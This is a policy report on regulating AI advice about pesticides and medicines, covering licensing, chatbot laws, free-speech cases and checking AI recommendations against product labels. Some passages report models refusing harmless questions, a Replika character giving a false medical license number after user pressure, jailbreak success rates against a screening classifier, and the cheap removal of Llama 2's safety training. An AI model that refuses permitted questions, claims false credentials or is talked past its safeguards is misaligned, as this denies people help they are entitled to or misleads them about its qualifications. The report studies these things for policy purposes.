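Revoking a license is more complicated. A regulator could stop every copy of a faulty system within hours, whereas investigating hundreds of careless doctors would take years. But every patient would lose the service at once. The arrests at Done put many patients' treatment at risk, and an AI prescriber could have far more patients. Before revoking the license, the state would need a plan for those patients. It would also have to stop the company from returning with the same model under a new name, much as Done's founder set up a second business.

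The threat of losing a career or going to prison can't deter software, so a license can't make an AI system personally accountable as it does a human adviser. A physician can also refuse an employer's order to approve more prescriptions, but a company that owns an AI system can adjust it to approve more. The penalties therefore have to fall on the company and its managers, and the license should require enough insurance to pay for an error that affects thousands of patients.

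### What a pesticide test would measure

California's examination for pest control advisers would be a poor test for software. Its 70 percent pass mark may be adequate for a person who has completed the required coursework and will look up each label before writing a recommendation, but an AI system that got 30 percent of its doses wrong would be dangerous.

A better test would use whole cases, like the invented treatment at Rivera Farms. The examiner would give the AI a crop, a pest and a field, but not mention the beehives to the east or the crew picking grapes next door. The system would have to ask about the surroundings, choose a product registered for almonds in California, and get the dose, total quantity and waiting periods right. A computer or a clerk could check most of those details against the label.

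Other parts need expert judgment, and the most important is deciding whether to spray at all. The advisers in Lee's project often recommended no action, but a system that always recommends a pesticide would score well on a test in which every field needs one. Examiners should therefore include fields with few mites and many natural predators. Several licensed advisers should judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

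Licensed advisers should also take the test to provide the missing human error rate. The results could support separate certificates for insects, weeds and plant diseases, which California also treats as separate examination categories.

A supervised trial could then copy Utah's phases, with a licensed adviser signing every recommendation at first and only a sample later. It would take longer than a trial of prescription renewals because an almond grower may not know whether a treatment worked until harvest. Orchards sprayed in the same valley in the same summer also share their weather and much of their pest population, so 250 of them are closer to one season's experience than to 250 independent cases. The trial should therefore cover several regions and at least two or three seasons.

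Utah's Office accepts AI products from any field where a state rule is an obstacle, so its program is not limited to medicine. But the program works because companies want relief from a licensing law. Where a state lets anyone recommend a pesticide, a company needs no relief and has little reason to submit its AI to such a test. California's licensing law would give companies a reason, but the state would have to create an exemption from it.

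## Could AI be kept to permitted subjects and qualified users?

Certification is slow, and the company behind a general chatbot may never apply for it. Domain gating is more direct, because it restricts which questions a system answers or which users it serves. Several states already restrict chatbots in this way, mainly to stop companies offering AI therapy or AI "doctors" with false credentials. These laws do not cover pesticide advice, and few cover advice about animals.

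### Gates by subject, product and user

On October 28, 2026, New York enacted a law to protect children that limits some exempt chatbots to specified subjects. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors and takes effect on January 1, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the law also covers users whose age the company has not checked, and that it exempts some chatbots. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is exempt only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

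A pesticide dealer could use this exemption by limiting its chatbot to questions about the products it sells. An investigator could test that limit by asking the chatbot for help with a history essay. But "unable" is a demanding standard. A language model instructed to stay on topic can still occasionally answer other questions, while a program that chooses from prewritten answers can't.

The formularies in Utah's prescribing pilots restrict AI by product. They are easy to enforce because a prescription names the drug in a standard way. In open conversation, a user may misspell the name or only describe the pill, so the software has to work out which product the user means.

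OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, reserves full access for health professionals. Americans normally prove their status with a National Provider Identifier, which the federal government assigns to health care providers. But anyone can look up a physician's number in a public registry, and having a number doesn't prove that the holder is licensed. A reliable check must confirm that the license is valid and that the user is the person named on it. DEA already requires something close to this for electronic prescriptions of controlled substances. An approved organization verifies the prescriber's identity, and the prescriber signs each order with two separate proofs, such as a password and a one-time code.

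An AI farm tool could check a user's license number against California's public records of licensed advisers, but it would also have to confirm that the user is the license holder. The license should also be relevant to the question; a podiatrist's license, for example, should not be enough to unlock advice on chemotherapy.

### New York's bill on professional advice

The original text of another New York measure, *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), went much further. It would have prohibited owners from letting their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime for a person to give without the required license. Injured users could have sued, and telling them they were talking to a machine would not have been a defense.

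The bill lists the professions by their article numbers in state law. They are medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering, architecture, psychology, social work, mental health counseling and law. The bill therefore covers advice about medicines for people and animals, but not advice about pesticides.

Even the original bill would not have banned every useful answer about health, because it relied on existing unlicensed-practice law. Under that law, a layperson may explain how antibiotics work but may not diagnose a stranger's infection and prescribe a dose. But a developer would have had to find this boundary in millions of conversations. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objected that the bill was presented as a measure against impersonation but imposed liability even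 when nobody had falsely claimed a license. The New York State Bar Association (2026) supported the bill, which would also have protected lawyers from a new competitor.

Legislators narrowed the bill in May 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious, in a way that would be illegal for a person. Users could no longer sue under the bill, but the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

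A chatbot that recommends an antibiotic without posing as a doctor would probably comply with this version. The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, without voting on its passage. It will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers act.

### Therapy bans and false credentials

AI therapy laws are the nearest enacted model for a ban on professional advice by AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, following earlier ones in Illinois and Nevada. The laws differ in strictness. Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, while Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently.

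Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for billing or keeping notes, but may not let it counsel clients directly or draw up a treatment plan without review. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy".

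Companies can try to fit this exception by changing how they describe a product. Newsday reports that the makers of Earkick, a chatbot, stopped describing it in therapy and medical terms and did not limit access in Illinois, while Ash, another app, blocked users there. A similar law on pesticides would have the same weakness if a company could relabel its spray recommendations as crop education. Legislators could avoid this if they defined the banned advice by its content, such as a dose for a particular field, as California's definition of a recommendation already does.

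Utah chose a lighter rule, which allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect the private information users share with them (Quartz, 2026).

AB 489, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), bars AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing their health advice. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. It applies to every profession licensed under the "healing arts" division of the state's code. That division includes veterinarians, and Sotelo (2025), in *Update, Discussion, and Possible Action on 2025 Legislation Impacting the Board*, listed the bill among those the state's veterinary board was monitoring. Pest control advisers get their licenses under the Food and Agricultural Code, so a chatbot that falsely claimed to be one would not violate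 AB 489.

The Medical Board of California (2025) recorded no opposition to AB 489. This is understandable, since an honest developer loses little by giving up false credentials, and its AI can still suggest a dose.

| Measure | What it restricts | Veterinary advice | Pesticide advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill, original | Answers that would amount to unlicensed practice | Covered | Not covered |
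| New York bill, amended | Impersonating a licensed professional | Covered | Not covered |
| California's AB 489 | Implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Covered | Not covered |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Not covered | Not covered |

### The AI companies' own rules

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to give tailored advice that requires a license, "such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. After some news outlets concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, Karan Singhal, who led the company's health work, said the model's behavior had not changed.

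As worded, OpenAI's policy could cover pesticide advice, but only where the law requires a license to give it. A business that used OpenAI's model to recommend miticides for particular orchards might break the policy in California but comply with it in a state that doesn't license pesticide advisers.

Anthropic's policy, as updated in September 2025, requires a business that uses its models to give the public medical guidance to have a qualified professional review the output first and to disclose that it uses AI. General wellness advice, for example on sleep or exercise, is exempt. Google's terms for developers who build on its Gemini models prohibit using the models in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Its general policy on prohibited uses, from December 2024, also bans deceptive claims of expertise in fields such as health and law. Neither company's rules single out pesticide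 advice.

These policies mostly regulate what customers do with a model and don't necessarily make the model refuse. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of language models and measured how often the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share fell from 26 percent for 2022 models to about 1 percent for 2025 models. This decline is hard to reconcile with policies that treat medical advice as a restricted use.

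### Do the limits hold?

A developer can limit a model by giving it instructions, training it to refuse, or adding a separate program that screens questions and answers. Instructions alone are weak. Gary Weissman and colleagues (2025) told two models to stay within FDA's conditions for decision software that is not a medical device, but both still gave specific treatment advice of the kind FDA regulates, particularly in emergency scenarios.

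False credentials are easier to prevent, at least for companies that try. According to White, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the test in which chatbots on five other websites gave false license numbers. A character on one of the five, Replika, at first declined to give medical advice and suggested seeing a health care provider, but it gave a license number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. New York's amended bill might excuse the operator if a court treated that instruction as deliberately bypassing the safeguards.

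Separate screening programs can be much stronger. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built one to block help with chemical and other weapons. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, it cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. An earlier version had refused far too many. In a public challenge in February 2025, 4 of 339 participants still got through every level.

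Advice about farm chemicals and medicines would be harder to screen than advice about chemical weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make nerve gas, but growers ask for pesticide doses every day. The same question may come from a licensed adviser, a grower who can lawfully decide alone, or someone who plans to spray a crop the pesticide isn't registered for, and the wording often won't show which.

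Crude filters can also block harmless questions because they contain alarming words. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright, and GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones generally handle such questions better. But pesticide questions often contain words like "kill" and "poison", so developers should test for this error.

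Even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless questions if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 questions about pesticides, and 200 of them would lead to a dangerous recommendation. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others gives:

dangerous questions blocked = 0.95 × 200 = 190

harmless questions blocked = 0.02 × 99,800 = 1,996

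More than ten users lose a harmless answer for every dangerous answer the filter prevents. That may be a good trade if the filter prevents a fatal dose and the users can easily ask someone else, but it is a poor one if the danger is only a wasted spray. A legislature that requires such a filter should therefore ask developers to report the harmless questions it blocks as well as the dangerous ones it misses.

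### Is a chatbot's advice protected speech?

In the United States, a law that forbids answering a question may violate the First Amendment. The closest case is *Hines v. Pardue*. Ronald Hines, a Texas veterinarian, retired from full-time practice in 2002 and launched a website about pet care, and people began emailing him questions (Hudson, 2024, *Texas law violates telemedicine vet's First Amendment rights, 5th Circuit rules*). His advice was often free, according to the court's opinion (Willett, 2024). He posted a disclaimer and prescribed no medicine, but the state's veterinary board charged him with breaking its rule on physical examinations.

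Hines lost the first case when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that the First Amendment did not protect a professional's advice about an individual's circumstances, according to the Cato Institute's *Hines v. Alldredge*. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. Hines sued again and won in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Telehealth Veterinarian Wins Speech Suit Over Emailed Care* (2024) quotes the court's finding that Texas had failed to show that the harms it feared "are real".

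A chatbot developer can't rely completely on this ruling, because Hines had a veterinary license. A state could also bring better evidence than Texas did, such as tests in which chatbots gave wrong doses, or documented poisonings. However, nobody has good figures on how often AI advice injures people or animals.

The Supreme Court strengthened the protection for spoken advice on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning therapy that aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the lower courts had upheld the ban as a rule on professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports that the Court rejected this argument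 8 to 1. Colorado's law, as applied to talk therapy, must pass strict scrutiny. Under this test, described in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the government has to prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision could undermine states' authority to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Her concern is relevant to AI advisers because a chatbot's advice is only words, which will make it harder for a state to defend a ban as a rule on conduct.

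But the ruling may not reach ordinary licensing laws. *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (Mauler and Osorio, 2026) points out that the majority called the question before it "a narrow one". Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* emphasizes that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint. A law against unlicensed dose recommendations does not favor one viewpoint, since it applies equally to advice to take more of a drug and advice to take less.

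Other appeals courts have upheld licensing laws against similar challenges:

- In *Del Castillo* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit let Florida require a dietitian's license from a health coach who sold individual diet advice. It treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct.
- In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), the Second Circuit upheld New York's license requirement for a Virginia counselor who wanted to treat New Yorkers by video.
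- In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit set aside an order protecting a nonprofit that trained people who were not lawyers to give free legal advice. It held that the lower court had applied too strict a test.

All three decisions came before *Chiles*, so courts may now have to reconsider some of their reasoning. The Florida case is the closest parallel to a ban on AI health advice because the coach gave individuals paid advice without a license.

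Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, the judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to AI. Users' rights may matter more than the developer's, because a patient has an interest in hearing medical information whoever or whatever produces it.

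Bans on claiming false credentials are the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Restrictions on prescribing are also fairly safe legally, since a prescription authorizes a sale as well as expressing an opinion. A ban on answering questions about doses carries much more legal risk.

### Who loses when a chatbot refuses?

A credential check would admit licensed advisers and physicians but shut out smallholders and uninsured patients, who would lose the most because they have the fewest alternatives.

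A filter on pesticide questions needs an exception for emergencies. If a parent asks a chatbot what to do after their toddler drinks weedkiller, it should at least give the poison control number and tell the parent to have the container ready. Similarly, a system could refuse to choose a restricted-use product for an uncertified grower but still explain the label's warnings and how to find a licensed adviser.

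Some users would turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A state can require a company to restrict access to its own website, but the developer can't recall or update copies that people already have. There is no good estimate of how many people would switch. Running such a model takes some technical skill, though other companies can offer it through an ordinary app.

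Strict access rules could therefore lead the most determined users to the AI systems with the fewest safeguards, while denying help to many people who only want to use a product safely.

### Restricting the purchase instead

A control on sales works whether the bad advice came from a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or a neighbor. It also raises fewer free-speech problems, because selling pesticide is conduct rather than speech.

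Britain's limits on paracetamol (acetaminophen) are evidence that such controls can save lives. In 1998 the government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales over the next 11 years were 43 percent lower than expected from earlier trends, or about 765 fewer deaths. Most of the benefit probably came from making impulsive overdoses harder, so the study doesn't show how well pack limits protect people from bad advice.

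Purchase controls also fail to stop some sales, as the online weedkiller sales in California and the antibiotic sales in Ho Chi Minh City showed. And they can't prevent harm from something the user already owns. The table compares the two kinds of control in five situations.

| Situation | Would gating the answer help? | Would gating the purchase help? |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertified grower wants a restricted-use pesticide | A little; advice is available elsewhere | Yes, if the dealer checks |
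| A grower plans to exceed the label's maximum dose of an ordinary miticide | Yes, if the system knows the current label | No |
| A customer wants an antibiotic for a cold | A little | Yes, if pharmacies insist on a prescription |
| A man wants to replace table salt with sodium bromide | Yes, if the system asks what the substitute is for | Only if the law restricts bromide sales |
| A patient wants to stop a seizure medicine | Yes | No |

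Pesticide and prescription laws already control the purchases in the first and third rows, so restricting a chatbot's answers would add little there. Restrictions could prevent more harm in the other three rows, where no pharmacist or dealer has to approve the decision. A ban on the whole subject would still be a poor approach, because it would also block warnings that patients need. A chatbot can refuse to plan an abrupt withdrawal from a seizure drug and still explain that stopping suddenly can cause dangerous seizures.

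## Could AI advice be bound to the product label?

Label-binding would let an AI system answer a grower's question about miticides but prevent it from recommending anything the product's label doesn't permit. It is narrower than a filter that blocks a whole subject. It suits pesticides best, because growers already have to follow the label. Physicians and veterinarians are often allowed to depart from the label, so a strict version would stop AI systems from suggesting some lawful, useful treatments.

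### From a draft to a checked recommendation

A label check could work in five steps:

1. The system identifies the exact product, the place, and the crop or patient. A brand name isn't enough, because companies sell different formulations under similar names. An American grower can copy the EPA registration number from the container.
2. It retrieves the current label for that product in that place.
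3. It turns the label's limits into separate fields, or looks them up if someone has already done so. An instruction not to spray within 14 days of harvest becomes a field called "harvest interval" with the value 14.
4. Ordinary code compares the AI's draft with each field. For this to work, the AI has to enter the crop, dose and dates in a form as well as explaining them in a message.
5. If every check passes, the system releases the draft. If one fails, the AI can correct the draft and submit it again. If a fact is missing or the label is unclear, the system escalates the case to a qualified person.

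The second step can go wrong even with an official source. *EPN Comments on EPA's White Paper* (2024), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, explains that EPA approves a "master label" for each product, but the company may sell the product with more limited directions. A system that relied on the master label could approve a use that isn't on the grower's label. It should ask the grower for a photograph of the label, or at least its date.

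Instructing the model to follow the label would be simpler for a developer but less reliable. Weissman and colleagues found that models sometimes break such instructions, and a persistent user may talk a model out of them. Code that compares 0.24 with 0.20 gives the same answer every time, however the user phrases the request. An inspector can also read the code and test it on thousands of cases.

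The form is the weak point because the AI's message may not match it. If the AI enters two sprays in the form but writes "three" in its message, the grower will receive a recommendation that the code hasn't approved. The developer can prevent this by having the code copy the crop, dose and dates from the form into the message, and letting the AI write only the explanation around them.

Bayer has tried a similar division of labor on a different task. *Digital Technologies to Streamline Pesticide Registration Processes and Field Applications* (Riter, Hovinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for companies that want to change where they make a pesticide. A fixed decision tree with more than 40 branching points sorts the requests, flagging simple ones for quick review and the others for more data. Officials can see which rule produced each result and still make the final decision.

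### Three sprays for spider mites

To see how the check works, suppose Miticide M, the invented product from Rivera Farms, contains 0.64 pounds of active ingredient per gallon. The recommended 16 fluid ounces per acre is an eighth of a gallon, so each spray supplies 0.08 pounds per acre. The label allows 0.20 pounds per acre per season.

An AI adviser drafts a plan for three sprays, on July 8, July 22 and August 5. The grower expects to harvest on August 15. The season's total would be:

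3 × 0.08 = 0.24 pounds per acre

| Field | Label's limit | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Almonds are on the label | Almonds | Pass |
| Dose per spray | At most 0.10 pounds per acre | 0.08 pounds | Pass |
| Time between sprays | At least 10 days | 14 days | Pass |
| Total for the season | At most 0.20 pounds per acre | 0.24 pounds | Fail |
| Time from last spray to harvest | At least 14 days | 10 days | Fail |

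Each dose is lawful by itself, so a person who checked only the dose could easily approve this plan. The code rejects it.

The AI might drop the middle spray to bring the total down to 0.16 pounds, but the August spray is still too close to the harvest, so the code rejects the second draft too. If the AI drops the August spray instead, the plan passes both checks. The message to the grower should then give August 5 as the earliest lawful harvest date, in case warm weather ripens the nuts early.

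The approval is reliable only if the grower's records are complete. Suppose the orchard received another 0.08 pounds of the same active ingredient in May, under a different brand name. If the label's limit covers every product with that ingredient, two more sprays would bring the total back to 0.24 pounds, and only one would be lawful. A system that doesn't collect records of earlier sprays would wrongly approve both. Patients can likewise exceed the limit for acetaminophen by taking two cold remedies that contain it.

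### Systems in Ghana, Britain and Pennsylvania

Researchers have built parts of this procedure. *Pezego-HITL*, the system for Ghana, comes closest. It uses a farmer's report to query a regional pesticide database, and an audit step then checks the ingredients, dose and timing in the draft advice against that database. Government extension officers review the drafts. The system stores the advice they approve and can reuse it when a later report matches the crop, pest and growth stage.

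The researchers scored the system on two measures. The policy alignment rate is the share of answers that satisfy every rule, so an answer with a permitted ingredient but the wrong harvest interval fails. The agronomic utility rate gives partial credit for useful details such as dose, dilution and safety instructions. On 1,240 simulated cases, the full system scored 94 percent for policy alignment and 95 percent for utility, compared with 62 and 78 percent for the same language model alone. With a weaker model that anyone can download, policy alignment rose from 44 to 86 percent.

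These are large gains, but even with the better model, about one answer in 17 still broke a rule. One possible reason is that the audit step is itself a language model, not fixed code. Reusing stored advice is also risky, because advice an officer approved last year may conflict with this year's label. The system would have to recheck stored answers whenever a label changed.

Officers also reviewed 135 reports from training sessions and made substantive changes to 19. In 16 of those, they corrected or added details about the choice of pesticide or its dose, such as a local brand name or the amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. Much of that information is on a product's label, so a better database could probably have saved them some of the work.

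Some of the same researchers had already built a system for British pests, described in *PestMA* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The system divides the work among three AI agents: one drafts the advice, another searches for missing information, and a "validator" checks the result. In 68 test scenarios, it had to decide whether the grower needed to treat at once. The validator raised accuracy from 86.8 to 92.6 percent, or four more correct decisions.

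PestMA's validator compares the number of pests with a published threshold for treatment. It doesn't read labels, but it helps decide whether to spray at all, which a label check leaves open. In one scenario, a sugar beet field had half as many nematodes as the threshold, so the correct decision was not to treat them. Another computer program supplied the correct answers for the test, so the results don't show whether following the advice would have saved a crop.

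Penn State Extension's chatbot, Tilva, draws mainly on the university's own reviewed publications, along with weather and soil data and approved websites. Educators test its answers, especially on riskier topics. Penn State's *Over 40,000 answers later, Extension tool Tilva's impact is growing, evolving* reports that people have used it more than 40,000 times since January, and that every answer now includes an option to consult a human expert.

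Good sources should reduce errors, but Penn State doesn't describe checking recommended doses against the current label. A reviewed article can be older than the label on the grower's container. Tilva has also received questions from 152 countries, and a treatment that is lawful in Pennsylvania may be illegal in some of them.

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for farm chatbots. The proposed system would never recommend an off-label dose, and it would refuse or escalate risky questions when it lacked evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they caution that retrieving documents does not guarantee a correct answer.

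### Pesticide labels are still mostly PDFs

The United States doesn't yet have an official database that could support a full pesticide check. EPA's *Benefits of the Adoption of Structured Content and Digital Pesticide Labels* (2023) lists many of the fields such a database would need, including the crop or site, the maximum dose, the number of applications per year, the minimum time between treatments, the harvest interval and any geographic restrictions. Another field, for the total amount of an active ingredient across products, would catch the extra spray in May.

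Companies send EPA their labels as PDF files with no standard format. Doses often appear in long passages of text and vary with field conditions. Hovinga (2026), a regulatory manager at Bayer, emphasizes in the presentation *From Paper to Pixels* that putting a PDF online does not make it a digital label, because software can't readily apply the rules in a PDF.

EPA plans two kinds of improvement to pesticide labels. A structured label puts the information in a standard order but can still be a PDF. The label check requires the second kind, a structured digital label, which stores each item as data that software can search and compare.

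EPA has made slow progress on digital labels. In a pilot that began in 2014, EPA and its partners standardized most of the label but not the application instructions, which matter most for checking a dose. The agency later decided not to adopt that system. In March 2024 the Environmental Protection Network complained that EPA still had no prototype, at least 20 years after recognizing the idea's potential. By December, EPA had planned a trial of a data model for labels, according to its slides in *Digital Labeling Updates* (2024).

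In March 2025, the EPA announced the first labels in a new structured format, for metamitron, a chemical that thins the fruit on apple and pear trees (EPA, 2025). The Weed Science Society of America (WSSA) had assembled 14 extension experts to suggest improvements to labels, because applicators and educators often find them hard to understand.

An advisory workgroup finished its report three months later. Dreilinger, Hovinga and Arling (2025), in *PPDC Label Reform Workgroup (LRWG) Update to Full PPDC*, recommended voluntary structured labels first and digital labels in the longer term. Much of the basic work remained, including agreeing on standard phrases and testing whether the new format saves time. The workgroup asked for a successor to continue this work.

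Then the whole advisory committee stopped work. *AAPCO Meeting*, a March presentation by the head of EPA's pesticide office, reported that the committee's charter had expired and that its workgroups could not continue without a new one (Messina, 2026). EPA has since moved to re-establish the committee, and it took nominations until September 16, 2026 and expected to fill the seats by November. Even if the work resumes quickly, companies will not have to submit digital labels unless EPA changes its regulations.

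AI developers don't have to wait for EPA. TELUS's *Beyond the recommendation* (2026), a marketing article, advertises a library for California's pest control advisers of more than 15,000 labels, which it says manufacturers have verified. Developers could also use AI to extract the limits from PDFs. In 2023 EPA was not confident that AI tools could reliably match doses with field conditions. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgment should be tested again, although the chatbots in GROW's trial did poorly on label questions.

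Extraction has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a label has 30 limits, and the AI copies each one correctly 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it copies the whole label correctly is:

0.99³⁰ = 74 percent

So about a quarter of the labels in the database would contain a mistake, and the code would apply each mistake to every farm that used the product. If a person or a different model also copied each label separately, comparing the two versions would expose most slips. The comparison would miss an error if both misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so the manufacturer or regulator should also approve the final record.

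### Drug labels are easier to find than to apply

Medicines are well ahead of pesticides in having labels that software can read. EPA notes that FDA began requiring companies to submit drug labels electronically in 2004. The labels now use a format called Structured Product Labeling, and the National Library of Medicine publishes them on a free website, DailyMed. Software can identify a drug's ingredients and strength and go straight to a standard section, such as the one on who should not take it.

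Within those sections, however, many limits are written as ordinary sentences. Metformin's label, for example, rules out the drug for patients with severe kidney disease and gives a numerical cutoff. A developer would have to convert that sentence into a data field, and the system would also need the patient's latest kidney test, which Doctronic's AI may not have.

Some label limits have exceptions that software cannot judge by checking a database. The label for lamotrigine, the drug in the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, recommends that patients stopping it reduce the dose in steps over at least two weeks, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal. Software can detect a three-day withdrawal plan, but a physician has to decide whether a patient's rash justifies it.

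### What a label check would miss

A recommendation can pass every label check and still be bad advice. The label for Miticide M permits spraying almonds whether or not the orchard has enough mites to justify it. If the leaves are yellow because the soil drains poorly, spraying would be lawful but wouldn't help. A label check would therefore need to be paired with a threshold test like PestMA's, and someone would still have to identify the pest correctly.

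Requiring the pest's name to appear on the label wouldn't solve this problem, and it would block some treatments that section 2(ee) of FIFRA allows. But a product may not work on a pest that its label omits. A better rule would have the system warn the grower and ask for evidence, such as a university trial, before recommending the product.

Pesticide labels also mix firm limits with conditions and matters of judgment. The instructions in this table are invented but typical.

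| Instruction on the label | What the system could do |
|---|---|
| Do not apply more than 0.20 pounds per acre per season | Check the total in code, using the grower's records |
| Do not spray when the wind exceeds 10 miles per hour | Release the advice with this condition, for the applicator to check on the day |
| Use the higher dose for severe infestations | Check the maximum in code and ask an adviser to judge the severity |
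| Growers should alternate this product with other miticides | Show the advice without treating it as a legal limit |

The last row matters because pesticide labels contain recommendations as well as requirements. If software treated every "should" as a "must", it would reject lawful uses, and growers might stop taking its warnings seriously.

Other restrictions are not on the container. Some labels refer growers to an EPA website, Bulletins Live! Two, which has extra limits for areas with endangered species. California counties can also add conditions to a grower's permit. The system would have to check these sources for the particular field and date, or tell the grower that it had not.

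Some dangerous chemicals have no approved label for the use a person asks about. No label gave a dose of sodium bromide for seasoning food, so the man who replaced table salt with it did not exceed a labeled dose. A label-bound system should therefore recommend a chemical only when it finds a label that covers the use. A system that checked only for label violations might find none and release the advice.

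### Departures with a professional's approval

Binding AI advice strictly to the label would fit pesticide law fairly well, if the code allowed lawful variations such as a lower dose. It would also fit the law on medicated animal feed, which is just as strict. But it would be much too strict for most human medicine. For example, FDA has approved amitriptyline for depression, but doctors commonly prescribe low doses of it for nerve pain. A label-bound AI could not suggest the drug for nerve pain, or renew a prescription for that use even if a physician had already judged it appropriate.

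Veterinarians would have the same problem when they treat pets with human medicines. For livestock, a strict check could block the only effective treatment for a sick animal, even when the veterinarian has met every condition for extralabel use.

A more workable rule would let an AI system depart from the label only if a named professional approved that particular case. The professional would need existing legal authority to make the decision, so the options would differ by product.

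| Product | Who could approve a departure | What approval could not override |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | Nobody on the farm; the grower would need government permission | The label's maximum dose and list of crops |
| Medicine for a person | A prescriber acting within their license | Controlled-substance rules and FDA's safety programs |
| Drug for an animal | A veterinarian with a valid VCPR | FDA's bans on extralabel use of certain drugs, and its rules on medicated feed |

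Code could still check parts of an approved departure from the label. In the European Union, it could use the legal formula to calculate the minimum withdrawal period for meat. The United States has no such formula, so the veterinarian would have to give the system the period and its scientific basis.

The main practical difficulty is the number of approvals. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 prescriptions a day and 21 percent are off-label, the share that Radley and colleagues found in office practice. If a physician needs three minutes to review each of those 210 prescriptions, the reviews will take 10.5 hours a day. Done's clinicians showed that a person can sign much faster than that, and a company would have a strong incentive to hurry the reviews.

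An approved list of well-supported off-label uses would leave the physician fewer cases to review. Medicare already consults such lists when it decides whether to pay for off-label cancer drugs. If a medical body listed the 27 percent of off-label use that had better scientific support in Radley's study, the physician would review about 153 cases instead of 210. Those remaining cases also benefit most from a second look.

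Professionals may also get used to clicking past the system's warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computerized drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of the alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient. An AI system should therefore ask for approval only when a draft departs from the label. It should show the label's limit next to the proposed dose and require the professional to enter a reason.

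Each approval would leave a record of the professional's name, the label's limit and the reason for departing from it. A licensing board could search these records by professional and quickly find anyone who had approved thousands of departures using the same sentence as the reason.

The rule should apply only to new recommendations. A patient who already takes amitriptyline for nerve pain on a doctor's orders should still be able to ask a chatbot about its side effects or whether it is safe to take with a new cold remedy.
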